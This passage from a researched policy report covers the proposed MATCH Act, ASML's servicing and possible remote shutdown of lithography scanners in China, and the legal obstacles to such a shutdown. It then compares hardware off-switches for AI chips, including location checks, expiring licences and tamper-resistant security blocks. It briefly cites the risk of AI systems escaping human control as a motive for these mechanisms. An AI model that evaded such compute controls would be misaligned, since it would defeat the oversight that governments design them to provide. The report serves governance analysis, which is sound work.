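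China might also find substitutes for some parts, though ChinaTalk thinks parts would be a greater problem than labour. A DUV scanner's light comes from an excimer laser, which wears out. The main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. If ASML left, whether they could still deliver lasers would depend on how governments wrote and enforced the rules. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply lasers instead, and unauthorised copies of toolmakers' parts are already common in the industry. With a fleet this size, a fab can also strip one dead scanner for parts to keep several others running. But stripping scanners shrinks the fleet, and a Chinese laser would have to match the original closely enough to keep the yield up.

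According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's lithography scanners could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, because Chinese companies have no comparable substitute. They can already make etching and deposition machines at or near the standard that advanced chips require, although not quickly enough to replace a whole fleet. The evidence as a whole suggests a decline over more than one year, starting with the finest layers.

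An engineer who knows how to change a scanner's laser may not know how to get past a software lock imposed by ASML. Still, China could assign as many programmers as it liked and let them experiment on hundreds of similar machines. A scanner would probably be harder to unlock than the Polish trains were, but a method that worked on one machine would probably work on others of the same model.

### What the MATCH Act would do

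The MATCH Act attempts to make ASML's withdrawal a legal requirement. Its supporters object that American toolmakers have had to leave advanced Chinese fabs while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers continue to work there. According to ChinaTalk, servicing in China provides up to a quarter of some companies' income. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute had also recommended restrictions on ASML's servicing of immersion scanners in China and a presumption against selling China any more lithography machines.

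Members of the House introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would extend a ban on selling key chipmaking machines to the whole of China, and it names all immersion DUV scanners among those machines, whatever their precision. It would also require a licence to service machines at any fab that makes advanced chips or belongs to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, and officials would have to refuse that licence.

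American officials would first ask allies to adopt the same rules. If an ally hadn't done so within 150 days, the United States would claim jurisdiction over that ally's machines, mostly on the ground that they contain or depend on American technology. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt. The law would expire after five years.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) later softened the part about servicing. Representative Baumgartner proposed it for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April. It would still require a licence for servicing, but would no longer order officials to refuse one. One clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", which could mean either the allies' standard or the presumption of denial that the preceding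 clause sets for exports. The committee advanced the bill that day by 36 votes to 8. In June, Baumgartner offered similar terms as an addition to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | House bill as introduced | Baumgartner's April version | Terms reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing machines at the listed fabs | Licence required, and officials must refuse it | Licence required | American permission required |
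| Time for allies to match the rules | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not reported |

The defence bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House passed its 2027 version in July by 216 votes to 212 (News Radio 94.3 WSC, *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill*, 2026). That month, senators were preparing to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The main remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support for the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

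According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and expected to release the text within days. As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law, and the final wording on servicing was not public. The reported compromise would let ASML apply for US permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier version would have banned servicing them.

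### A licence gives more leverage than a ban

A ban on servicing could weaken China's chip industry, but it would be a poor bargaining tool. As introduced, the bill would let officials lift American controls on an ally's exports once that ally had adopted its own, but it has no provision for lifting them in return for anything China does. If officials must refuse every licence until the law expires, Beijing gains nothing by making concessions.

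A licensing system without automatic refusal is more flexible. The United States could approve servicing for six months at a time and make each renewal depend on Chinese behaviour, such as continued exports of rare earths. This would work like an expiring authorisation, except that the permission would be a legal document and the machine would deteriorate gradually after the permission lapsed. Beijing might find the threat believable because officials could carry it out by letting the licence expire.

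ChinaTalk sees some advantage in Congress limiting the president's discretion. American negotiators could tell their Chinese counterparts that the restrictions came from Congress and were not negotiable, which might reduce retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that being able to refer Chinese negotiators to Congress over another law was "very useful". This helps an administration that wants to keep the restrictions, but not one that wants to trade them for something.

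Either version would also give Chinese fabs time to prepare. With the longest possible extension, allies would have 240 days under the introduced bill and 300 under Baumgartner's. The bill would require an official who wanted to grant the extension to weigh the risk that China would use it to stockpile machines. China could also stockpile lasers and other parts.

### How a servicing ban could close the remote channel

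The introduced bill defines servicing broadly, covering both remote and in-person work, including diagnosis, calibration, troubleshooting and "updating software or firmware". Baumgartner's April version has the same definition. A strict ban would stop ASML from using its remote channel for almost every purpose a Chinese fab allows.

The fab would then have an obvious reason to close the connection and nothing to gain from leaving it open. Closing it would prevent ASML from sending a shutdown command later. ASML would also lose its telemetry, and with it much of its ability to notice that someone had moved a scanner or was taking one apart. American officials who wanted both a servicing ban and a remote shutdown would therefore have to order the shutdown first. The two measures would then reinforce each other, because ASML's engineers would not be there to help restart the machines.

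ASML might need a licence to send a disabling command inside a firmware update, even though disabling a scanner is hardly "servicing" in the ordinary sense. The US government could grant the licence quickly if it wanted the scanners to stop. A disconnected cable would be a more serious obstacle, because the command could not reach the scanner.

The softer terms reported in December might avoid this problem. If the United States approved remote diagnosis at some fabs, those fabs would probably stay connected, at least until they found another way to get the same help. A government that wanted to be able to shut the machines down would therefore have a reason to keep licensing some service, though saying so would likely prompt the fabs to disconnect.

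### Whether ASML's presence helps or hinders a Chinese rival

The dispute over servicing is partly about who learns more from it. China has wanted its own advanced scanners for many years, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists official targets of making immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China has either missed the first target or only just met it, depending on what counts as making a machine. Chiu reported in October 2026 that leading Chinese chipmakers might receive a domestically built machine before the end of the year.

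Chiu argues that these new scanners are not ready for production, and that American and allied companies speed up the scanners' progress by continuing to service machines in China. One plausible reason is that a fab with working ASML scanners can try out a Chinese one beside them, compare the results layer by layer, and return to ASML's machines whenever the new one fails. Without ASML's help, it would have to risk its output on an unproven machine. Chiu adds that Washington needn't wait for the MATCH Act, since existing American export rules provide a way to respond.

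*Lithography War*, by @lithos_graphein, argues against making ASML stop servicing its machines in China. ASML's service contracts keep its engineers close to the machines and give the fabs a reason to protect its secrets. If ASML had to leave, a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, would be free to service about 350 scanners and copy them part by part. It could also access the data they generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein compares this to leaving 350 stealth bombers in China, and thinks it would let China build the machines that export controls now deny it.

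The same essay argues that selling China some immersion scanners keeps local competitors out of the market. Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's, the author says, but Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs because the fabs have built their processes around ASML's specifications. A Chinese start-up would face the same barrier for as long as ASML stayed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues more simply that limits on sales push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Dassen has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. @lithos_graphein writes under a pseudonym, so readers can't check whether the essay's author has one too.

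LithoWar's strongest argument is about incentives. A Chinese fab that let a competitor dismantle a working scanner today would lose the scanner's output and probably ASML's support. Once that support was withdrawn, the fab would lose only the output. It would still want to run its good machines, so the dismantling would probably begin with the ones that had failed. A remote shutdown would increase the incentive to dismantle scanners, because it would make hundreds of them useless at once and their owners would lose no output by taking them apart.

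The claim about data is less convincing. If even the fabs can't see the data now, a Chinese toolmaker would still have to extract it and work out what it meant without ASML's models or design records. Gilli and colleagues' argument that owning an EUV machine isn't enough also applies to immersion scanners, but less strongly. They are simpler, and China is further along with them, so reverse engineering should help more. It would probably still take years to turn what engineers learned into a machine a fab could rely on.

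A withdrawal is likely to reduce China's chip output first and help its toolmakers later. How much each effect matters depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. @lithos_graphein thinks the chips China can make with its present scanners will become obsolete, so time is "Washington's friend", and that the bill's supporters are sacrificing lithography because they believe artificial general intelligence is imminent. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive might reasonably accept a stronger Chinese toolmaker in the 2030s in return for fewer Chinese AI chips now.

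### Whether the Dutch would carry out a threat

Beijing has little reason to think that the Netherlands would shut down scanners in China during peacetime, because the Dutch government is fighting to let ASML keep servicing them. Stanciuc reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection on a visit to Beijing on 25 November, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

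The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went further in parliament the next day. He said the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026), and warned that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. He also objected that the bill covers technology that can't make AI chips, and promised to try to stop it from taking effect even if Congress passed it, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has a reason to publicise a quarrel between allies, but Dutch and British outlets reported much the same position.

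The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Faisal. Jetten argues that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe. This dependence gives the Dutch a reason to guard their control of ASML, and a hidden switch that served American policy would undermine that control.

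The Netherlands could still order ASML to disable the machines in a war. It has restricted ASML's sales to China several times, and Berendsen's point that it makes its own decisions on export controls doesn't rule out tightening them. An attack on Taiwan could quickly change the Dutch government's mind. But by then Chinese fabs would probably have disconnected their scanners, since Beijing would know about the attack before anyone else.

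ASML also has a lot to lose. China is likely to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 28% of its total sales, though most of those machines are outside China. A servicing ban would cost it the Chinese part of that business. A remote shutdown could damage the rest, because every customer that pays ASML to maintain a machine would have seen that ASML's access can be used to disable it.

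Beijing could retaliate too. In July it denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

### What it could do to the supply of memory chips

People who buy computers and phones would bear some of the cost. The MATCH Act would single out fabs including those of CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of DRAM and flash memory. Samsung and SK Hynix also make a great deal of memory in China, but the bill would exempt their existing fabs for as long as they remain in foreign hands. ASML would have to target a shutdown command just as carefully, because stopping every scanner in China would hit Samsung and SK Hynix, two of its largest customers.

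Even without a mistake of that kind, losing the Chinese companies' output could raise prices everywhere, because memory chips from different makers are close substitutes. As a rough guide, if a share *s* of world supply disappears, the price rises by about

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx \frac{s}{e_d + e_s}$$

Here *e_d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *e_s* is the percentage by which other makers raise output. The numbers in this example are invented. If 5% of supply were lost overnight, with *e_d* at 0.2 and *e_s* at 0.05, the price would rise by about 20%. If the same 5% were lost over several years, rivals would have time to build fabs, and with *e_d* at 0.4 and *e_s* at 0.6, the price would rise by about 5%.

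A remote shutdown would resemble the first case, and a servicing ban the second. A shutdown would also do more harm if memory were already scarce, because the other makers would have no spare capacity.

Faisal reports that some observers expect Washington to keep granting servicing licences even if the MATCH Act becomes law, because a major disruption to Chinese chip production could raise inflation worldwide. If Chinese officials expect the same, they will be sceptical of a threat to withdraw service and even more sceptical of a threat to stop every scanner at once.

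## Who could lawfully order a shutdown

Beijing could also doubt such a threat because no government clearly has the legal power to carry it out. Most of the relevant laws let officials forbid ASML to sell or service machines, but don't clearly let them order it to disable one. ASML can probably stop some machines remotely, but its customers own them, so it may have no right to do so.

TSMC owns its scanners, so it can switch them off whenever it likes and can ask ASML to help. The legal questions are harder when the owner refuses, cannot be reached or is acting under duress.

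### What ASML's contracts might allow

The *General terms and conditions* on ASML's website cover its purchases from suppliers, not its sales to chipmakers. Its contracts with chipmakers don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them lets ASML stop a machine, or on whose instructions.

A contract clause letting ASML disable a machine remotely would have a precedent, since companies that sell machinery on credit sometimes reserve the right to lock it if the buyer stops paying. But a chipmaker that has paid in full has little reason to accept such a clause unless it is more worried about an invader using the machine than about ASML shutting it down.

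Without such a clause, ASML would have to rely on the permission its customers give it to do maintenance. That permission doesn't extend to disabling a machine at a government's request. ASML also keeps the rights to its software and could presumably end a customer's licence for a serious breach, but that wouldn't automatically entitle it to disable the machine remotely.

If ASML stopped a machine without permission, the owner could claim damages. At the €2,000 a minute used earlier for an idle scanner, a 30-day stoppage would cost €86 million, more than the €79 million average price of an immersion scanner. Sellers usually cap their liability, but Chinese and Taiwanese law don't let a company exclude liability in advance for harm it causes deliberately, and Dutch courts are very reluctant to allow such exclusions.

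Withdrawing service is easier to defend, because ASML could argue that the law left it no choice. Dutch members of parliament have asked whether a ban on servicing would amount to forced breach of contract. In his reply of 12 May, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), Minister Sjoerdsma described the American bill but did not answer the question. When the members asked again in June, he referred them to that reply.

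A Chinese court might not accept that defence. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun cites a recent case in Nanjing in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. A foreign company had suspended payments to a Chinese one because of a third country's sanctions, and the Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan, about $12 million.

### Whether a shutdown would be a computer crime

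A scanner's control system is a computer, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and China all make it a crime to interfere with someone else's computer without authority. Dutch law punishes people who intentionally and unlawfully break into a computer or make its data unusable. Taiwan's criminal code punishes people who cause damage by interfering with a computer without good cause. In China, disrupting a computer system can bring up to five years in prison if the consequences are serious, and more than five if especially serious.

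These laws all depend heavily on whether the person had permission, so TSMC's consent would probably protect an ASML engineer who stopped TSMC's machines. An engineer in Veldhoven, ASML's home town, who stopped a scanner in Shanghai against its owner's will could be breaking Dutch law as well as Chinese law, because the engineer would be acting in the Netherlands. Dutch law excuses people who carry out an official order, but generally only if the official had the power to give it, so the engineer's defence would depend on the Dutch government's powers.

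Chinese courts have sometimes protected a maker's remote lock. The manufacturer Zoomlion sold concrete pump trucks on instalments and could lock them by satellite link if buyers fell behind. A man used a GPS jammer to unlock several trucks, and the courts convicted him of damaging a computer system. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other judges. The case is unlikely to help ASML, because Zoomlion was protecting a debt, whereas ASML would be disabling paid-for machines on behalf of a foreign government. No court in any of the three countries appears to have ruled on a toolmaker disabling machines for a foreign government.

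### What the Dutch government can forbid

Dutch export control rests mainly on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Sjoerdsma told parliament that export control is not an export ban, and officials judge each licence application on its merits, but they can refuse a licence for a machine, a part or a piece of software. In September 2024 the MP Laurens Dassen (not ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen) asked whether the government planned to stop renewing licences for spare parts for machines already sold to Chinese companies (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*). The government could force ASML into partial service denial by refusing those licences.

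Officials can't use the licensing system to bring about a shutdown in the same way, because the process starts with a company asking for permission to send something. If ASML doesn't want to send a shutdown command, officials have no application to decide.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Netherlands can't unilaterally control goods not already covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports. That seems too strong, since the Dutch introduced their own licence requirement for immersion scanners in 2023. But CSIS is probably right that broader controls would take a lot of legislative work, which would be a serious problem in a war that might cut ASML's connection to the machines within hours.

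Sanctions have similar limits. The EU could forbid ASML from dealing with an occupied fab, but all 27 member governments would have to agree. Sanctions also normally freeze property or ban transactions, rather than require a company to shut down a machine that somebody else owns.

### The emergency law used on Nexperia

The Netherlands has an emergency law that can compel companies to act. Under the original text of the Goods Availability Act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), a minister can order anyone who holds a good to change it, leave it alone, maintain it or use it differently. Ministers can require compliance outside the Netherlands, and the original penalty for deliberate disobedience was up to two years in prison. "Goods" include intangible things, which presumably covers software.

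This power does not seem to let ministers make ASML change the software on a scanner in Taiwan. Ministers can use the act only to keep goods available in a war or a related emergency, and a shutdown makes a machine unavailable. In its explanatory memorandum, the Dutch government said it wanted to make requisitioning effective and was worried about losing goods that could serve the war effort. The minister must also give the order to someone who holds the good. TSMC holds the scanner, while ASML holds only its own software, servers and parts.

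A government lawyer could reply that ASML's software is a good, and that a reversible lock keeps the scanner available for later use by stopping an invader from wearing it out. This argument is strained, and no court appears to have considered it. Parliament has also amended the act since 1952. A decree appointing inspectors, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), refers to an Article 2a that the original act didn't contain.

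The act is better suited to denying service. A minister could order ASML to keep certain spare parts in the Netherlands in case of an emergency there, though the state would have to compensate ASML for its losses.

In 2025 the Dutch government showed it was willing to read the act broadly. The economic affairs minister invoked it on 30 September because of "serious governance shortcomings" at Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The minister feared that Nexperia's chips would become unavailable in an emergency. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) describes the case as exceptional.

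The minister told parliament that the order allowed him to block or reverse harmful decisions inside the company. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out that the act's provisions don't explain those powers. A government that read them into a law about keeping goods available might read other powers into the same law during a war.

The Nexperia case is still a weak precedent for a remote shutdown. The Dutch minister intervened in a company based in the Netherlands to keep its chips available, and he let normal production continue. A shutdown order would aim to stop production, and it would affect machines abroad that belong to someone else.

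China quickly responded by blocking Nexperia's exports from China, which The Economist says severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. CSIS reports shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico. On 19 November, 50 days after invoking the act, the Dutch government suspended the order. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), it welcomed the steps China had taken to restore supplies as "a show of goodwill".

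The legal fight continued without the order. In May 2026 Wingtech and an affiliate announced a claim in Guangdong that they provisionally valued at about €1 billion (EconoTimes, *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court*, 2026). A Chinese court later froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch maker of chip equipment (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026).

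In November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). ASML would face the same problem after a shutdown, because even if a Dutch court accepted that the company had obeyed a lawful order, a Chinese court could still seize its property.

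### How American rules reach Dutch machines

The United States can restrict ASML even though the company is Dutch. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can apply to goods made abroad with American technology. If ASML uses American software to make a machine, for example, the United States can require a licence before the machine goes to a particular country or company. According to The Economist, ASML would have to comply or face hefty fines and other penalties.

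The MATCH Act would define that reach very widely. Under the bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a foreign-made item could fall under American rules in any of these ways:

- A company made it using American technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of them.
- It contains any controlled American parts, however few.
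- It contains chips that officials presume somebody designed or made with American technology.

American rules normally disregard controlled American content worth up to 25% of a product sent to China. For a €79 million scanner, that is almost €20 million of parts. If the threshold were zero, a single controlled part would bring the scanner under American rules. The rule on chips would be even harder to avoid, because a scanner contains many chips and engineers design most chips with American software.

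The bill would also let officials restrict the use of essential components already under American jurisdiction. They could, for example, bar Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary in San Diego, from supplying lasers for particular machines.

All these provisions let officials require licences, refuse them or prohibit something, but none lets them order ASML to disable a machine. ASML can obey a ban on servicing by staying away from the machine. To obey a shutdown order, it would have to enter the control system and stop the machine, which could be a crime both in the country where the engineer is working and in the country where the machine is installed. A court would probably want clearer authority for such an order than a power to regulate exports.

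The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is probably the closest thing in American law to a power to compel a shutdown. In a declared emergency, it lets the president "direct and compel" certain dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, if the property or the person dealing with it is under American jurisdiction. A president could try to use it against Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, or against ASML's staff in the United States. Whether "dealings" would include remotely stopping a customer's machine in another country is untested.

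Governments could get a similar result less directly by attaching conditions to future export licences, such as requiring the buyer to agree in writing that ASML could stop the machine in certain circumstances. ASML would then be relying on the owner's consent, which is much safer legally than an emergency order. This wouldn't help with machines already delivered, unless officials attached the condition to parts or service. A Chinese buyer might also prefer to go without rather than agree.

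Europe could also resist American orders. Sjoerdsma told parliament that EU law has several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using them. One is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The statute would protect ASML only if the EU added the MATCH Act to the list of laws it covers, and ASML might then be unable to obey both American and EU law. Opposition to the bill goes beyond the Netherlands. The EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns about it on 30 November, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

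### How China punishes companies that comply

China issued two sets of rules in April 2026 that put foreign companies in a difficult position. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) says the rules contain little that is conceptually new but organise and expand tools China has developed since 2020.

China's Decree 834, on supply chains, took effect on 7 April. It lets officials investigate a foreign company that breaks off normal transactions with Chinese customers in a way that violates market principles and threatens serious harm to China's supply chains. They can then restrict the company's trade and investment, or forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. Unlawfully collecting supply-chain information in China can also bring penalties. A toolmaker that used telemetry to tell the US government where its Chinese customers'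 machines were might fall under this provision, though nobody seems to have tested that.

Decree 835, issued on 13 April, targets foreign laws that reach into China. Once officials identify a foreign measure as improper, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help to do so, according to the translation in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. ASML's Chinese subsidiaries might qualify, but its Dutch parent presumably wouldn't.

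Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists the penalties for helping to implement a foreign measure that China considers improperly extraterritorial. China can put the foreign companies and people involved on a Malicious Entity List, then freeze their property, fine them, deport their staff or ban their products. It can extend these penalties to companies they control. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue for compensation. Anyone who defies a formal prohibition order can also face restrictions on leaving China, which is a serious concern for a company with engineers in Chinese fabs.

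Beijing has used rules of this kind. On 2 May it forbade Chinese companies and citizens to comply with American sanctions on five refineries accused of handling Iranian oil. It issued that order, which didn't concern chips, under older rules rather than Decree 835. When Dutch members of parliament asked what the Malicious Entity List would mean for Dutch companies, Sjoerdsma declined to speculate.

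If the MATCH Act becomes law, the United States could punish ASML for continuing to service a Chinese fab, and China could punish it for stopping. A remote shutdown would put ASML in a worse position with China, because the company would be stopping machines rather than just declining to service them.

### Applying the law to Taiwan and China

The legal risks differ greatly between stopping TSMC's machines with its consent and stopping a Chinese company's machines against its will.

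| | Taiwan, with TSMC's consent | China, against the owner's will |
|---|---|---|
| Right to stop the machine | TSMC can grant it | Only if a contract grants it, and nobody has reported such a clause |
| Claims by the owner | Unlikely | Almost certain |
| Computer-crime risk | Low if the consent is valid | High in China, and real in the Netherlands |
| Government order | Not strictly necessary | Needed as a defence, but no law clearly provides for one |
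| Chinese retaliation | Likely | Almost certain |

In Taiwan, the main legal problem is proving that TSMC still consents to a shutdown. An invader could capture its executives and force them to withdraw permission, or managers at its Hsinchu headquarters and in Arizona could give conflicting instructions. TSMC could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what would justify a shutdown and naming people outside Taiwan who could confirm it. It may already have done so privately.

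Taiwan's government has a stronger claim to give the order than the Dutch or American governments, because the machines are on its territory. The president can issue emergency decrees with the cabinet's agreement to avert imminent danger to the state, but must submit them to the legislature for approval within ten days. The president could probably use such a decree to order TSMC, and perhaps ASML's staff in Taiwan, to shut down the machines. It wouldn't bind ASML's engineers in Veldhoven, but they wouldn't need an order if TSMC had agreed and ASML was willing.

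Even then, ASML might not be willing to disable the machines. In a statement to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) said that national security is a responsibility of governments and that suppliers can't judge which Chinese chipmakers should fall under export controls. The statement was about sales, but it suggests that ASML would probably want written instructions from the Dutch government before stopping the world's most important fabs. An informal request would give ASML little legal protection if it were sued.

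ASML would also risk its Chinese business. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could treat TSMC as a Chinese company and a shutdown of its machines as an attack on China's supply chain. TSMC's consent would not protect ASML if Beijing regarded the people who gave it as separatists.

Without a government order, ASML would have little legal defence for disabling machines in China, and the Dutch government would struggle to find a law that allowed such an order in peacetime. The government could instead have its intelligence or military services send the command, with ASML's voluntary help. Dutch law lets those services break into computers under supervision, but no one has tested whether they could use that power to disable hundreds of commercial machines in a country the Netherlands was not at war with. China would probably treat the operation as sabotage by a foreign state, whoever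 sent the command.

The Dutch parliament could settle much of the uncertainty by passing a law specifying when a minister may order a toolmaker to disable a machine. This would make the threat of a shutdown more believable to an invader of Taiwan, but it would also confirm to all chipmakers that the Dutch government could turn off their machines.

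## How proposed off-switches for AI chips compare

American lawmakers and researchers are debating a similar off-switch for AI chips, much more openly. Companies use these processors to train and run AI systems. Many are GPUs (graphics processing units) that the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. ASML's reported ability to stop a scanner probably comes with its maintenance access. An AI chip doesn't need an engineer to visit, so someone would have to design an off-switch into it. The switch would be one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip that lets someone verify or limit how or where the chip is used.

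### Why some researchers want to limit chips remotely

The more immediate purpose is to enforce export rules. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but buyers in third countries can resell them. Large-scale smuggling undermines the controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reported. Buyers would pay little for smuggled chips if an off-switch stopped them from working.

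The other purpose is to verify an agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments may one day want such a halt, because AI systems could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Each government would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. Chips are the easiest thing to check, since training a leading model can take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). If states didn't trust each other's monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort, because everyone would also lose the benefits of existing AI systems. A mechanism inside the chip might let harmless work continue.

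*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips with a global chip registry, export controls and production caps.

Off-switches for AI chips could enforce a treaty or export controls, which differ in who consents to the limits. A state that signs a treaty accepts limits on its own chips in return for limits on other states' chips. Under export controls, one government limits chips that someone else has bought.

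### Checking where a chip is

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back, which shows which chip answered. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the answer. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer.

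Real signals are slower, because they travel through optical fibre and network equipment. CSET estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can show that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur and not in China, but not which building it is in. A slow answer proves very little, since a congested network would also cause a delay.

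Location checks are also cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 per chip.

### Licences that a chip must renew

A licensing scheme for chips works like an expiring authorisation for scanners. A small processor on the chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator has to keep renewing. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops. In a version RAND describes, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a product that lets Intel unlock features on processors it has already sold.

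Some designs count computations instead of days. If a licence permits *A* operations, and a chip performs *s* operations a second for a share *u* of the time, the licence lasts

$$T = \frac{A}{s\,u}$$

On a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would last 30 days if the chip ran constantly and 60 days if it ran half the time. A regulator could use such licences to limit the size of a training run. European law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. That much computation would use up about 3,850 of these licences.

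### Petrie's security blocks

James Petrie has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which controls a piece of logic that the chip can't do without. Ansari considers this the most detailed design for a chip off-switch. It works roughly like this:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it out with a request for a licence.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence that includes this number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
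3. The block checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the silicon.
4. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance, which then falls with each computation.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the resulting faults make the chip useless.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of them.

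An attacker who defeats one block still has thousands left to defeat, but having so many blocks also makes accidental failures more likely. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing by accident in a given year, and a single failure makes the chip unusable. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1% of chips would fail each year, or 1,000 in a data centre with 100,000. Designers could let a chip tolerate a few failed blocks, but that would also make it easier to attack.

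Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add protection against physical attacks. This is a fair criticism of the published design, but probably not of the idea, since blocks twice as large would still use only 1% of an H100.

Another design, by Petrie and colleagues, places a single "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone breaks in, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole design depends on that one processor. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

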